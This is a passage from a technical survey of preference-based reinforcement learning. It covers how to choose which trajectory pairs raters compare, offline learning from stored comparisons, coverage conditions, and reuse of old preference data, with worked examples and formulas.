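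With $\beta = 10$, DPO ends near $\theta = 0.1$. The best reply's probability falls from 33% to 30%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. With a correct reward model and the same penalty, ordinary RLHF would reach about $\theta = -0.05$ and raise the average reward to 2.02. DPO's failure requires no noise beyond the Bradley–Terry model and persists with unlimited data. Gopalan and colleagues reduce it by adding extra variables to the loss, so that the implied reward is no longer limited to what the policy can express. They report better agreement with held-out preferences than with ordinary DPO.

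The comparison assumes that the separate reward model is correct, which is often untrue. But that model can be larger than the policy or have a different structure, and a developer can test it on new preference comparisons before using it to train the policy. In DPO, the policy itself defines the implied reward, so a flaw in that reward is already a flaw in the policy.

Some methods learn a policy without inferring rewards. Novoseller and colleagues divide these into methods that search over policy parameters and methods that learn which action people prefer in each state. They suggest that inferring rewards may need less data, because it extracts more information from each comparison.

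Wang and colleagues also study raters whose choices no reward function can explain. Suppose policy A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. None of the three is best, so the researchers look for a von Neumann winner, a possibly randomised policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other. If the three policies beat each other by equal margins, choosing among them at random with equal probability is such a winner. To find a von Neumann winner, two copies of the learner play against each other, and the rater's choice decides each round. When that choice depends only on how the trajectories end, each copy can run an existing algorithm designed for changing rewards. When it depends on the whole trajectory, the learner again has to keep a set of plausible models and search over policies.

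## Which trajectories should be compared next?

A learner that has run 300 trajectories could show a rater any of 44,850 pairs, but it may be able to get only a hundred labels. Active selection means choosing the pairs whose labels should help most. Most selection rules are designed to make the reward model more accurate, which isn't always what the learner needs to find a better policy.

### Scoring a pair

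A neural network gives a prediction without an error bar. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained several copies of their reward model and favoured pairs on which the copies disagreed. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train each copy on a different random resample of the labels and score a pair by the largest gap between two copies' predictions:

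$$u(\tau^1,\tau^2) = \max_{i,j}\,\big|P_i(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) - P_j(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2)\big|,$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that copy $i$ assigns to the first trajectory winning. If three copies predict 90%, 60% and 20%, the score is 0.7. If all three predict 50%, the score is zero, even though nobody could guess the label. The copies already agree that the two trajectories are about equally good, so one more label would change little. A rule based on predictive entropy, which measures how unpredictable the label is, would put that pair at the top of the list.

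A learner can also use such a score to decide whether to request a label. The algorithm in Wu and Sun's *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) requests one only when its uncertainty about the preference between two trajectories is large.

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error bars come from a formula. As before, let $z$ be the difference between two trajectories' summed features, and let $V = \lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top$ add up the differences the rater has already judged. The plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the current estimate, with a volume proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det V}$. D-optimal design chooses the set of new pairs that maximises

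$$\log\det\Big(V + \sum_{z} z z^\top\Big),$$

which shrinks that volume and so reduces the total uncertainty about the reward. For a single new pair,

$$\det(V + zz^\top) = \det V\,\big(1 + \|z\|^2_{V^{-1}}\big).$$

A learner that adds one pair at a time therefore picks the pair whose predicted reward gap has the widest confidence interval, which is the pair with the largest $\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$.

This version leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$, which makes lopsided comparisons less informative. Liu and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes designs that include it. The best design then depends on the weights the learner is trying to estimate, so the learner has to use its current estimate of them.

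G-optimal design aims to reduce the worst prediction error. It chooses the share $\lambda_z$ of the labels that each pair receives by solving

$$\min_{\lambda}\,\max_{z}\;\|z\|_{\left(\sum_{z'} \lambda_{z'} z' z'^\top\right)^{-1}}.$$

If the shares can be any fractions, a D-optimal design also minimises the worst error, and the largest squared norm equals $d$, the number of features. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved this in 1960, and Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) cite the theorem in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

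That theorem limits how much the choice of pairs can reduce error. A logistic label carries Fisher information of at most 1/4 about the gap it measures, so after $n$ labels the variance of the worst-predicted gap is at least about $4d/n$. With $d = 4{,}096$ features, as in LLaMA 7B, reducing the standard error of that gap to 0.5 takes at least about 65,000 labels under any design, provided that the pairs vary in all 4,096 directions and the learner has no other information about the weights.

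Zhao and Jun object that these criteria use only the width of each confidence interval and ignore its location. To predict which item wins, the learner needs only the sign of the reward gap. Their rule picks the pair with the largest

$$\min\{-\mathrm{LCB}(z),\ \mathrm{UCB}(z)\} = D(z) - |\hat w^\top z|,$$

where LCB and UCB are the lower and upper ends of the interval, $D$ is its half-width and $\hat w$ is the current estimate of the weights. The score is positive only if the interval contains zero, and it measures how much the interval must shrink before the winner is clear.

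Suppose the estimated reward difference is 3 ± 2 for pair A and 0.2 ± 0.5 for pair B. The interval for A runs from 1 to 5, so we already know which trajectory is better. The interval for B runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so either trajectory could be better.

| Score | Pair A | Pair B | Pair selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval half-width (D- and G-optimal, one pair at a time) | 2 | 0.5 | A |
| Disagreement about the chance of winning | 0.26 | 0.24 | A, narrowly |
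| Entropy of the label, in bits | 0.28 | 0.99 | B |
| Near-tie rule | −1 | 0.3 | B |

The disagreement row assumes that the copies' predictions span the interval. That row is almost a tie because saturation compresses A's wide range of reward gaps into probabilities from 73% to 99%.

### How many labels the near-tie rule saves

Zhao and Jun compare the two approaches on a simple problem with $d$ pairs, each of which tests a different feature. The reward gap is 1 in every pair except one, where it is a small number $\epsilon$. A rule based on width spreads its labels evenly and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to get every winner right. The near-tie rule soon stops labeling the easy pairs and needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With ten pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the width rule needs 1,000 labels and the near-tie rule needs 110, ignoring constants and logarithms.

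Their general guarantee belongs to a more elaborate method that works in rounds. Each round estimates the gaps more precisely than the last and drops the pairs whose winner has become clear. The leading term in the number of labels is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{\|z\|^2_{H(\lambda)^{-1}}}{(w^\top z)^2},$$

where $H(\lambda)$ is the Fisher information under the design $\lambda$. Dividing by the squared gap directs labels towards close pairs. No method that is reliable on every such problem can improve on this term by more than a constant, which depends on the largest reward gap and is about 19 for a gap of 5.

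The guarantee relies on confidence intervals that are valid only for comparisons chosen without looking at earlier labels, so after the last round the method collects a new label for every comparison it made during the rounds. The simple near-tie rule skips this step and has no general guarantee. Both versions assume that no pair is exactly tied. If a pair were, its interval would keep including zero no matter how narrow it became, and the simple rule could use much of the label budget on that pair.

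### When would the answer change the policy?

The near-tie rule suits a developer who wants a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, but one who wants a good policy needs the label on pair B only if it could change which policy the learner returns.

Suppose B compares a cheerful and a plain ending to a conversation, and both endings occur only after the assistant has given an instant answer. If asking a clarifying question is already known to be 3 points better than answering instantly with either ending, the learner will return the policy that asks, whichever ending wins. Labeling B therefore wouldn't help the learner choose a policy, even though it's uncertain which ending is better.

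Now suppose B's two trajectories come from the two best candidate policies in a deterministic environment. Labels on B could change which policy the learner chooses, but a near tie takes many labels to settle, and choosing the wrong policy loses little reward. If the true gap is equally likely to be 0.7 or −0.3, the learner initially prefers the first policy by an expected 0.2 points. If the first trajectory loses one comparison, that expected lead falls to 0.07, so the learner still prefers the first policy. Two losses in a row would change the choice. Even perfect knowledge of the gap would raise the expected reward by only 0.15 points. If ±0.5 means two standard errors, it takes about 340 labels on B to narrow the interval to ±0.2, which is narrow enough for an estimate of 0.2 to identify the better policy.

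Pair A can be more useful, although its winner is known. Suppose asking a clarifying question leads to A's better trajectory half the time and its worse one otherwise, while answering immediately always earns 1.2 points more than the worse trajectory. If A's gap is 5, asking earns an average of 2.5 points more than the worse trajectory, so the learner should ask. If the gap is 1, asking earns only 0.5 more, so the learner should answer. When both gaps are equally likely, asking is slightly better on average. But the better trajectory has a 14% chance of losing a comparison. If it loses, the expected gap falls to 1.1 and the learner should switch to answering. One label on A therefore raises the expected reward by about 0.09 points, while one label on B does not raise it at all.

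Pace and colleagues similarly conclude, from earlier theory and experiments, that narrowing down the set of policies that might be best takes fewer labels than learning as much as possible about the reward. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it.

### Choosing the prompt and the rater

When the comparison is between single replies, the learner can often choose the prompt as well. Mehta, Das and colleagues (2023) study this problem as an active contextual dueling bandit in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*. The learner picks prompts during a training phase, instead of receiving them from outside as in an ordinary contextual bandit, and is evaluated only on the policy it uses afterwards.

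The usual measure of success is the shortfall on the worst prompt,

$$\max_{x}\,\max_{y}\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\pi(x))\big),$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the reply that the final policy gives to prompt $x$. According to Zhao and Jun, Mehta and colleagues gave one of the first guarantees of this kind, and Das and colleagues' *Active Preference Optimization* (2024) relaxed the assumptions to fit the Bradley–Terry model better. Its selection rule favours the widest confidence interval. Such guarantees typically shrink in proportion to $d/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ labels, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many. For Das and colleagues, the comparison that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues make with their own result implies a rate of about $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, where $\kappa$ is again the inverse of the logistic function's smallest slope.

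Choosing prompts at random can leave the worst-prompt shortfall large. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 prompts, and the best reply to one of them, about tax law, depends on a feature that never differs between replies to the other 999. If the learner draws 200 prompts at random, with replacement, there is an 82% chance that it never compares two replies about tax law. Its data then contain no information about that feature, and its worst-prompt shortfall is no smaller than when it started. A rule based on interval width selects the tax prompt once the other intervals have narrowed, because comparisons on other prompts don't narrow the tax prompt's interval.

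The failure looks much milder when error is averaged over prompts, since a mistake on one prompt in 1,000 hardly changes the average. Zhao and Jun raise a related objection to the worst-prompt measure, that it considers only the hardest prompt and treats a reward model that finds the best reply as perfect, even if the model ranks all the others wrongly.

A learner may also have several raters to choose from. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give rater $j$ a consistency $\beta_j$, so that

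$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2 \mid j) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,(R(\tau^1) - R(\tau^2))\big),$$

and then choose the pair and the rater together. The most consistent rater isn't always the best choice. If the reward gap is 0.2, one label from a rater with $\beta = 2$ carries nearly four times as much information about the gap as one from a rater with $\beta = 1$. If the gap is 5, it carries about a thirty-seventh as much, because the consistent rater's labels are saturated. These figures assume that the learner knows each rater's consistency, which it would normally have to estimate too.

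### The learner must first produce the behaviour

The learner has to generate trajectories before a rater can compare them, whereas it can send any pair from a pool of written replies immediately. To compare a conversation in which the user pastes the formula with one in which the user gives up, the learner has to keep asking clarifying questions in new conversations until it has seen both outcomes. It can choose which policies to run, but chance also affects which trajectories they produce.

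Finding the right policies to run is also hard. The D-optimal criterion selects the two policies with the largest $\|\phi(\pi_1) - \phi(\pi_2)\|_{V^{-1}}$, where $\phi(\pi)$ is the average of the summed features under policy $\pi$. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm requires a search of this kind. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that this search is intractable in general, even when the environment has few states and its dynamics are known. Because the norm is convex, a policy that goes far in any one direction can score well while a blend of two such policies scores badly, so the learner may have to check a vast number of extreme policies to find the best one.

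### Exploring before any label is requested

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate exploration from labelling. Their algorithm, REGIME, has four stages:

1. Explore the environment without any labels until the learned model predicts the behaviour of every policy well.
2. In that model, find the two policies with the largest $\|\hat\phi(\pi_1) - \hat\phi(\pi_2)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, add their difference to the matrix $\Sigma$, and repeat this $N$ times.
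3. Run each of the $N$ pairs once in the real environment and send all the resulting trajectories to the raters.
4. Fit the reward weights to the labels and return the policy that is best for them.

The learner can plan all $N$ comparisons in advance because $\Sigma$ depends only on features, not on the raters' answers. Raters can then work in parallel, without waiting for the policy to train. The learner can also reuse the same trajectories to learn a different reward that uses the same features.

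To find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, up to logarithms and other factors, the algorithm needs

$$N_{\text{labels}} = \frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{trajectory pairs}} = \frac{S^2 A d + \kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm needs the larger number of both, because it asks for a label every time it runs a pair. The omitted factors include $H^5$ in the label count.

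Separating the stages saves the most labels when the environment is complicated and the reward is simple. The saving depends on $\kappa$, which grows exponentially with the largest possible reward gap. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 features and trajectory rewards between 0 and 1, learning the environment accounts for 400,000 of the 402,600 units in the larger count, so REGIME needs less than 1/150 as many labels as the earlier method. If the rewards lie between 0 and 5 instead, the reward part alone is about 2.26 million units, and REGIME saves only 15% of the labels.

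Because REGIME chooses its comparisons before seeing any answers, it may use labels to compare two kinds of behaviour that an early answer would have ruled out. Its second stage also requires the intractable search over policies.

Zhan and colleagues show that comparing two actions in the same state can reduce the exponential factor. They assume that the rater judges each action by its advantage under the best policy. The number of labels then grows exponentially with the largest advantage, which is never more than the largest trajectory reward and can be much smaller if the best policy can recover from one bad action. The algorithm collects a separate set of comparisons for each of the $H$ steps and needs a rater who knows what the best policy would do next.

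### Random exploration instead of a search

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replace the search over policies with random draws, as Novoseller and colleagues did in DPS. In each round, their algorithm RPO estimates the reward weights $\hat w$ from all the labels so far and draws new weights

$$\tilde w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\alpha \hat w,\ \beta^2 V^{-1}\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the spread. It then uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a good policy for the drawn weights, and has the rater compare one trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy.

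The choice of $\alpha$ depends on which kind of regret matters. With $\alpha = 1$, the draws centre on the current reward estimate, so the policies improve as the estimate does. With $\alpha = 0$, they centre on zero, so exploration ignores that estimate. As in DPS, the draws vary most where past comparisons gave the least information. According to the proof, each draw has at least about a one-in-twelve chance of exploring as much as an exact search would, which is high enough for the guarantee to hold.

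Up to logarithmic factors, the cumulative regret after $T$ rounds with $\alpha = 1$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$. With $\alpha = 0$, regret can grow linearly in $T$, but the learner returns a policy whose shortfall is of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3/T}$. Reaching a shortfall of $\epsilon$ therefore takes about $\kappa d^3/\epsilon^2$ labels, which is fewer than REGIME's $\kappa^2 d^2/\epsilon^2$ only if $d$ is smaller than $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 150$, RPO's bound is 15 times lower than REGIME's with 10 features and 27 times higher with 4,096.

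### Asking in batches

RPO queries the rater in every round, which is inconvenient if the rater is a person. Its second version, LRPO-OD, collects trajectory pairs without requesting labels until labeling all of them would multiply the determinant of $V$ by a chosen factor. It then uses D-optimal design to select pairs from the batch, repeatedly adding the pair that raises the determinant most and recalculating the scores. It stops once the selected pairs are as informative as one label on every pair in the batch would have been.

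For example, suppose $V$ is the identity matrix and a batch contains pairs with feature differences (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0.5). Labelling all four would raise the determinant of $V$ from 1 to 13.5. The learner starts with (2, 0), which raises it to 5. Labelling that pair again would raise it to 9, but labelling (0, 1) raises it to 10, so the learner chooses (0, 1). It then labels (2, 0) again and reaches 18, passing the target of 13.5 with three labels instead of four. Each choice lowers the scores of similar pairs, so recalculating after each one avoids the near-duplicates that the learner could select by simply taking the most uncertain pairs in a batch.

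Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that batching raises the regret bound only by a constant factor. The number of batches grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, $T$. With 10 features, trajectory features of norm at most 1 and batches that double the determinant, 10,000 rounds need at most about 100 batches. The proof doesn't guarantee fewer labels. They cite a result that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of labels proportional to $T$ to keep its regret at the order of $\sqrt T$, so no such guarantee is possible in general.

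The experiments used a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, with a program supplying labels from the true reward. RPO compared five pairs of 150-step trajectories in each of 30 rounds, so it used at most 150 labels. Over ten runs, its performance was close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the true reward 4.9 million times. LRPO-OD performed best and used the fewest labels. A version that collected batches but did not select within them needed considerably more labels, so the selection, and not just the batching, reduced the number needed.

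The contrast between 150 and 4.9 million overstates the gain. RPO ran 900 training steps of its reinforcement learning algorithm, while the baseline appears to have run 50. If each step used the same amount of simulation, RPO needed 18 times as much. The gain is worth that much extra interaction with a simulated cart, but not when a policy has to talk to real users. Balancing a pole is also a very simple task, and any errors the program made in judging trajectories were of a kind the Bradley–Terry model allows for.

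### When the learner cannot run anything new

In intensive care, researchers can't try out a treatment policy just to get a clinician's opinion of the result. The learner has only stored trajectories from past patients, without rewards, but it can still collect preferences. The simplest approach is OPRL, introduced by Shin and colleagues in 2022, which shows raters pairs of stored trajectories. The learner picks either pairs uniformly at random or the pair with the largest ensemble disagreement.

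Pace and colleagues propose comparing simulated trajectories instead. Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, first learns a model of the environment from the stored data. It then finds the best policy for each plausible reward function, in practice by training one policy for each copy in the ensemble. It picks the two policies whose simulated trajectories cause the most disagreement, and the rater compares those trajectories. The rater therefore sees only trajectories from policies that are best for at least one plausible reward function.

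The method favours trajectories whose reward is uncertain, because a label can resolve that uncertainty, but penalises those that pass through states the stored data barely covers. What would really happen in those states is also uncertain, and preference labels provide no information about it.

With $N$ labels, the shortfall of the final policy is at most

$$\epsilon_T + 2\alpha\kappa\, C_R\sqrt{\frac{c}{N}} \ \text{ for stored trajectories}, \qquad \epsilon_T + 2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c}{N}} \ \text{ for simulated ones.}$$

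Here $\epsilon_T$ is the part of the shortfall caused by errors in the environment model, and $c$ collects constants and logarithms. The factor $\alpha$, unrelated to RPO's setting, is 1 for uniform sampling and at most 1 for uncertainty sampling, so uncertainty sampling may bring no gain on hard problems. $C_R$ is a coverage number that measures how poorly comparisons between stored trajectories represent the best policy. It can be very large for whole trajectories, and if it is 5, learning from stored trajectories takes 25 times as many labels for the same bound. Simulation removes this factor because the learner can generate the trajectories it needs.

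Labels can't reduce the model error $\epsilon_T$, so they are less useful when the model is poor. The number of labels needed to reach a target shortfall $\epsilon$ grows as $1/(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2$. If the target is 20 points, a model error of 15 points requires nine times as many labels as an error of 5.

Pace and colleagues measured how many labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy's return, on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures are averages over six runs. The last column shows results for an online method that ran its trajectories in the real environment.

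| Task | Stored, uniform | Stored, uncertain | Simulated | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small star-shaped problem | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four connected rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |

In a simulator of patients with sepsis, uncertainty sampling from stored trajectories needed 642 labels, querying simulated trajectories needed 225, and the online method needed 75.

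The two columns for stored trajectories differ only in the selection rule. Choosing uncertain pairs saved about 35% to 40% of the labels on three tasks and almost none on the star-shaped problem. Sim-OPRL both uses simulated trajectories and restricts the comparison to policies that might be best, so the table can't show how much of the further saving comes from each change. On the star-shaped problem, performance fell after removing either the simulated trajectories' penalty for poorly covered states or the search for uncertain rewards, so both contribute there.

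The online method needs fewer labels because it can keep correcting its model of the environment. The gap is widest on the sepsis task, where Sim-OPRL needed three times as many labels, and this task is the closest to the medical problem that motivates Sim-OPRL. A practical advantage of simulated patients is that experts can judge them without seeing anyone's real records. But if the model is wrong, the experts may be judging a course of illness that could never happen.

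On the star-shaped problem, both Sim-OPRL and uncertainty sampling needed more labels when the stored dataset was small or came from a poor policy. Both did best with data from a nearly optimal policy. Data from an optimal policy made the reward harder to learn because the stored trajectories were too similar for a comparison to reveal much.

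## What does an existing preference dataset add to online learning?

A developer who trains a new assistant usually has comparisons left over from the old one. Reusing them costs almost nothing, and each label that still applies saves collecting a new one. But old comparisons can mislead a learner in two ways.

An existing preference dataset covers only what earlier policies did. Suppose the old assistant asked a clarifying question in one of every hundred conversations, and then made poor use of the answer. Raters rightly preferred the alternative in most comparisons involving those conversations. But a learner may conclude from the labels that asking is bad, because the dataset contains no conversation in which an assistant asks and then follows up well.

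Old comparisons also contain their raters' errors. Collecting more labels averages out careless slips but doesn't correct mistaken ideas about what is good. If the raters mistook length for thoroughness, another 10,000 labels from them would only make the learner more certain that long replies are better.

### How well do old trajectories cover a new policy?

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has only old comparisons of whole trajectories and can't collect more. (Zhan and Uehara also worked on REGIME.) Their algorithm, FREEHAND, finds the reward function that makes the labels most probable and keeps every candidate that fits almost as well. It then returns the policy that does best under the least favourable of these candidates:

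$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[r(\tau)]\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of remaining candidates and $\mu$ is a reference distribution of trajectories, usually one that produced the data. The learner subtracts the reference reward because preference labels determine only differences in reward.

Suppose the labels suggest that one policy beats the reference by 1.0 ± 0.3 points, and that another, which resembles little in the data, beats it by 1.5 ± 2. FREEHAND chooses the first, despite its lower estimate, because its worst case is a gain of 0.7 points and the other's is a loss of 0.5. An online learner could try the second policy to find out whether it is better, but an offline learner can't. If the true reward is among the remaining candidates, choosing by the worst case also ensures that the returned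 policy is at least as good as the reference.

How close FREEHAND comes to a target policy $\pi$ depends on coverage. For a candidate reward function $r$ and a true reward $r^*$, let

$$\Delta_r(\tau,\tau') = \big(r^*(\tau)-r^*(\tau')\big) - \big(r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big)$$

be the error in the predicted gap between two trajectories. The coverage number is

$$C = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi,\,\tau'\sim\mu}\big[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

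It is large if some reward function predicts the gaps in the dataset well but badly underrates the target policy. With $N$ labels and probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall from the target policy is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,C^2\kappa^2\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal{N}$ measures the number of candidate reward functions, and $\kappa$ is again the inverse of the link's smallest slope. The number of labels needed therefore grows in proportion to $C^2$.

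If $\mu$ is the distribution behind the second trajectory of each pair, $C^2$ is never larger than the trajectory coverage $C_{\text{tr}}$ from the discussion of outcome labels. $C_{\text{tr}}$ is the largest factor by which any complete trajectory is more likely under the target policy than in the data. Suppose the best policy always produces one particular conversation, which makes up 1% of the old data. Then $C_{\text{tr}}$ is 100, and only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs compare that conversation with a different one. Zhan and colleagues prove that in general no method can avoid needing more data as $C_{\text{tr}}$ grows. On the hardest problems with a given $C_{\text{tr}}$, every learner's shortfall is at least of the order of $\sqrt{(C_{\text{tr}}-1)/N}$ once $N$ is large.

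Restricting the set of reward functions can make $C$ much smaller. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, $C$ is at most the length of the feature difference between the target policy and the reference, measured relative to the variation in the dataset. Active selection uses the same kind of norm. If the existing pairs vary in the features that matter, the learner can evaluate a conversation it has never seen.

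### Why covering every step is not enough

Suppose an assistant writes two messages, each of which can be brief or detailed, and the state records only which message it is writing. A developer pools equal numbers of conversations from two older assistants. One always wrote a brief message and then a detailed one, and the other did the reverse. At each step, half of the messages in the data are brief and half are detailed, so no policy can make either choice more than twice as likely as it is in the data.

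The users like either brief messages or detailed ones, and a message of the kind they like is worth one point.

| Conversation | In the data | Value if users like brief messages | Value if users like detailed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, detailed | Half | 1 | 1 |
| Detailed, brief | Half | 1 | 1 |
| Brief, brief | Never | 2 | 0 |
| Detailed, detailed | Never | 0 | 2 |

Both kinds of stored conversation are worth one point whatever the users like, so every label is a coin flip. Even a million labels contain no evidence about which policy is better, and any learner loses at least one point on average in one of the two cases. If a rater had scored single messages, one conversation would have shown which case was true. In the formula, the wrong reward function makes no error on the data and a large error on the best policy, so $C$ is infinite.

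Zhan and colleagues use essentially this example to prove that step-by-step coverage is not enough for learning from trajectory preferences, even when the reward is a sum over steps. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm with the same bound on the number of labels and concludes that offline learning is strictly harder from preferences than from rewards.

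That conclusion is compatible with Jia and colleagues' proof that step-by-step coverage is enough up to factors of the horizon, because the two results make different assumptions about where the data come from. Jia and colleagues assume that one policy produced the data and chose each action from the current state alone. If such a policy writes a brief message half the time at each step, it would write two brief messages in a quarter of its conversations, and comparing these with pairs of detailed messages would reveal what users like. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution of trajectories. Pooling the logs of several assistants can break the stricter assumption even if each assistant satisfies it, so a developer should check for missing combinations of actions as well as missing actions.

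If the state is the full transcript, step-by-step coverage also fails, because the data never contain a brief message that follows another brief message.

Learning the environment's transitions requires weaker data coverage than learning the reward. When FREEHAND must estimate them too, its bound gains a second term that depends only on how well the data cover single steps, because the learner observes every transition directly.

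Comparisons of two actions in the same state also avoid the problem. If raters can judge each action by what the best policy would achieve after it, the data only have to cover the states that the best policy visits and the actions available there. When the best action is always clearly better than the others, the number of labels needed for a shortfall of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$.

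### Two ways a rater can be wrong

FREEHAND assumes that the true reward generated the labels, with only random noise. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, an earlier paper than the one on best-policy learning, drop this assumption. Each option $a$ is a vector of features with reward $\langle a,\theta\rangle$, where $\theta$ lists the true weights. The rater has a separate idea of the weights, $\vartheta$, and chooses according to

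$$\vartheta \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\theta,\ I/\lambda^2\big), \qquad P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\beta\,\langle a-b,\vartheta\rangle\big).$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures the rater's consistency, or "deliberateness". At $\beta = 0$ the rater guesses, and at very large values always picks the option that seems better. The parameter $\lambda$ measures the rater's "knowledgeability", which is how close their idea of the reward is to the true reward.

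Suppose the true reward gap between two replies is 1, and their features differ by a vector of length 1. A rater who knows the true weights and has $\beta = 1$ picks the better reply 73% of the time, so enough labels will identify it. If instead $\lambda = 1$, the gap the rater perceives is normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The rater then has a 16% chance of believing the worse reply is better, in which case more labels from that rater tend to strengthen the wrong conclusion.

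A learner that is given $\lambda$ can allow for this. Suppose its prior for the true gap is $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, so that either reply is equally likely to be better, and unlimited labels then show that the rater puts the gap at exactly 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the learner's estimate of the true gap is only 0.5, and it still gives the other reply a 24% chance of being better.

Knowledgeability therefore limits how much a dataset of any size can help. Even if the labels reveal $\vartheta$ perfectly, each true weight remains uncertain by about $1/\lambda$. A learner that could test one feature at a time, with a noise standard deviation of 1 per score, would reach the same precision after $\lambda^2$ scores. At $\lambda = 10$, the old labels can replace at most about 100 new scores per feature.

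Agnihotri and colleagues give $\lambda$ a second meaning. If the old labels come from the general public and the assistant now serves one person, $\lambda$ can describe how closely that person's tastes match the public's, even if the raters made no mistakes.

### Turning the dataset into a prior

Their algorithm, warmPref-PS, is a form of posterior sampling that uses the old comparisons to form its initial beliefs. Unlike the trajectory methods, it chooses single arms, like complete replies with $H = 1$, and its online feedback is a numerical score instead of a preference. Agnihotri and colleagues chose scores because developers often use a reward model as an automatic rater during training, since querying people is expensive.

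The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a normal distribution over the weights, $\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_0, \Sigma_0)$.
2. Multiply it by the probability of the old labels under the rater model, which gives an informed prior.
3. Draw one set of weights from the current distribution and choose the arm that would be best if those weights were true.
4. Observe a noisy score for that arm.
5. Update the distribution and repeat from step 3.

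With two arms and a gap distributed as $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, posterior sampling without old data is equally likely to try either arm first. After one old label from a fully informed rater with $\beta = 1$, the probability that it first tries the arm the rater preferred rises to 68%. If $\beta$ were 0, that probability would stay at 50%.

The exact distribution has no convenient formula, so the practical version, Bootstrapped warmPref-PS, minimises a loss with four parts:

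$$\tfrac12\sum_{s}\big(R_s - \langle A_s,\theta\rangle\big)^2 \;-\; \sum_{n}\log\sigma\big(\beta\langle a^w_n - a^l_n,\vartheta\rangle\big) \;+\; \tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\|\theta-\vartheta\|^2 \;+\; \tfrac12(\theta-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\theta-\mu_0).$$

The first part fits the scores $R_s$ of the arms $A_s$ tried online. The second fits the old labels, where $a^w_n$ beat $a^l_n$, and involves only the rater's weights. The third penalizes differences between those weights and the true weights $\theta$. A large $\lambda$ forces the two sets of weights to nearly coincide, so the labels count as evidence about $\theta$, while a small $\lambda$ means the learner can attribute the labels to the rater's mistakes. The last part is the original prior.

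Minimising this loss gives a single best guess rather than a random draw, so in each round the learner adds noise to the scores, ignores each old label with probability one half, and shifts the prior at random. The solutions then vary between rounds roughly as draws from the true distribution would.

### How many labels identify the better of two arms?

For a rater who knows the true reward, Agnihotri and colleagues give a formula for the number of old comparisons needed to identify the better of two arms with error $\epsilon$. If the prior favours neither arm and the reward gap is $g$, it reduces to

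$$N > \frac{\ln(1/\epsilon - 1)}{\beta g}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\beta g = 1$, a majority vote needs 11 comparisons to be right 95% of the time, although the right-hand side is 2.94, which suggests that three are enough. Each label is right 73% of the time, so a majority of three is right only 82% of the time.

The difference arises because the proof in the paper's appendix calculates the probability of the dataset as if all $N$ labels favoured the same arm. Three unanimous labels give odds of $e^3$, or 20 to 1, that the arm they favour is better, which is 95% confidence. But three labels are unanimous only 41% of the time. Otherwise they split two to one, and the learner can be only 73% confident.

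The formula therefore gives the lead that one arm must have, not the number of comparisons. A learner that can request new comparisons until one arm leads by three will be right 95% of the time and need about six comparisons on average. With a fixed dataset, it needs 11 for the same accuracy, because it can't stop early when the answer is clear or continue when it isn't.

The general theorem for $K$ arms uses the same calculation for each pair, but its other steps are so conservative that the mistake may not matter. For ten equally common arms, an error of 0.05 and a smallest scaled gap of 1, the theorem requires about 17,000 labels, or roughly 335 for each pair, which is far more than a majority vote needs.

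### How much regret does the warm start save?

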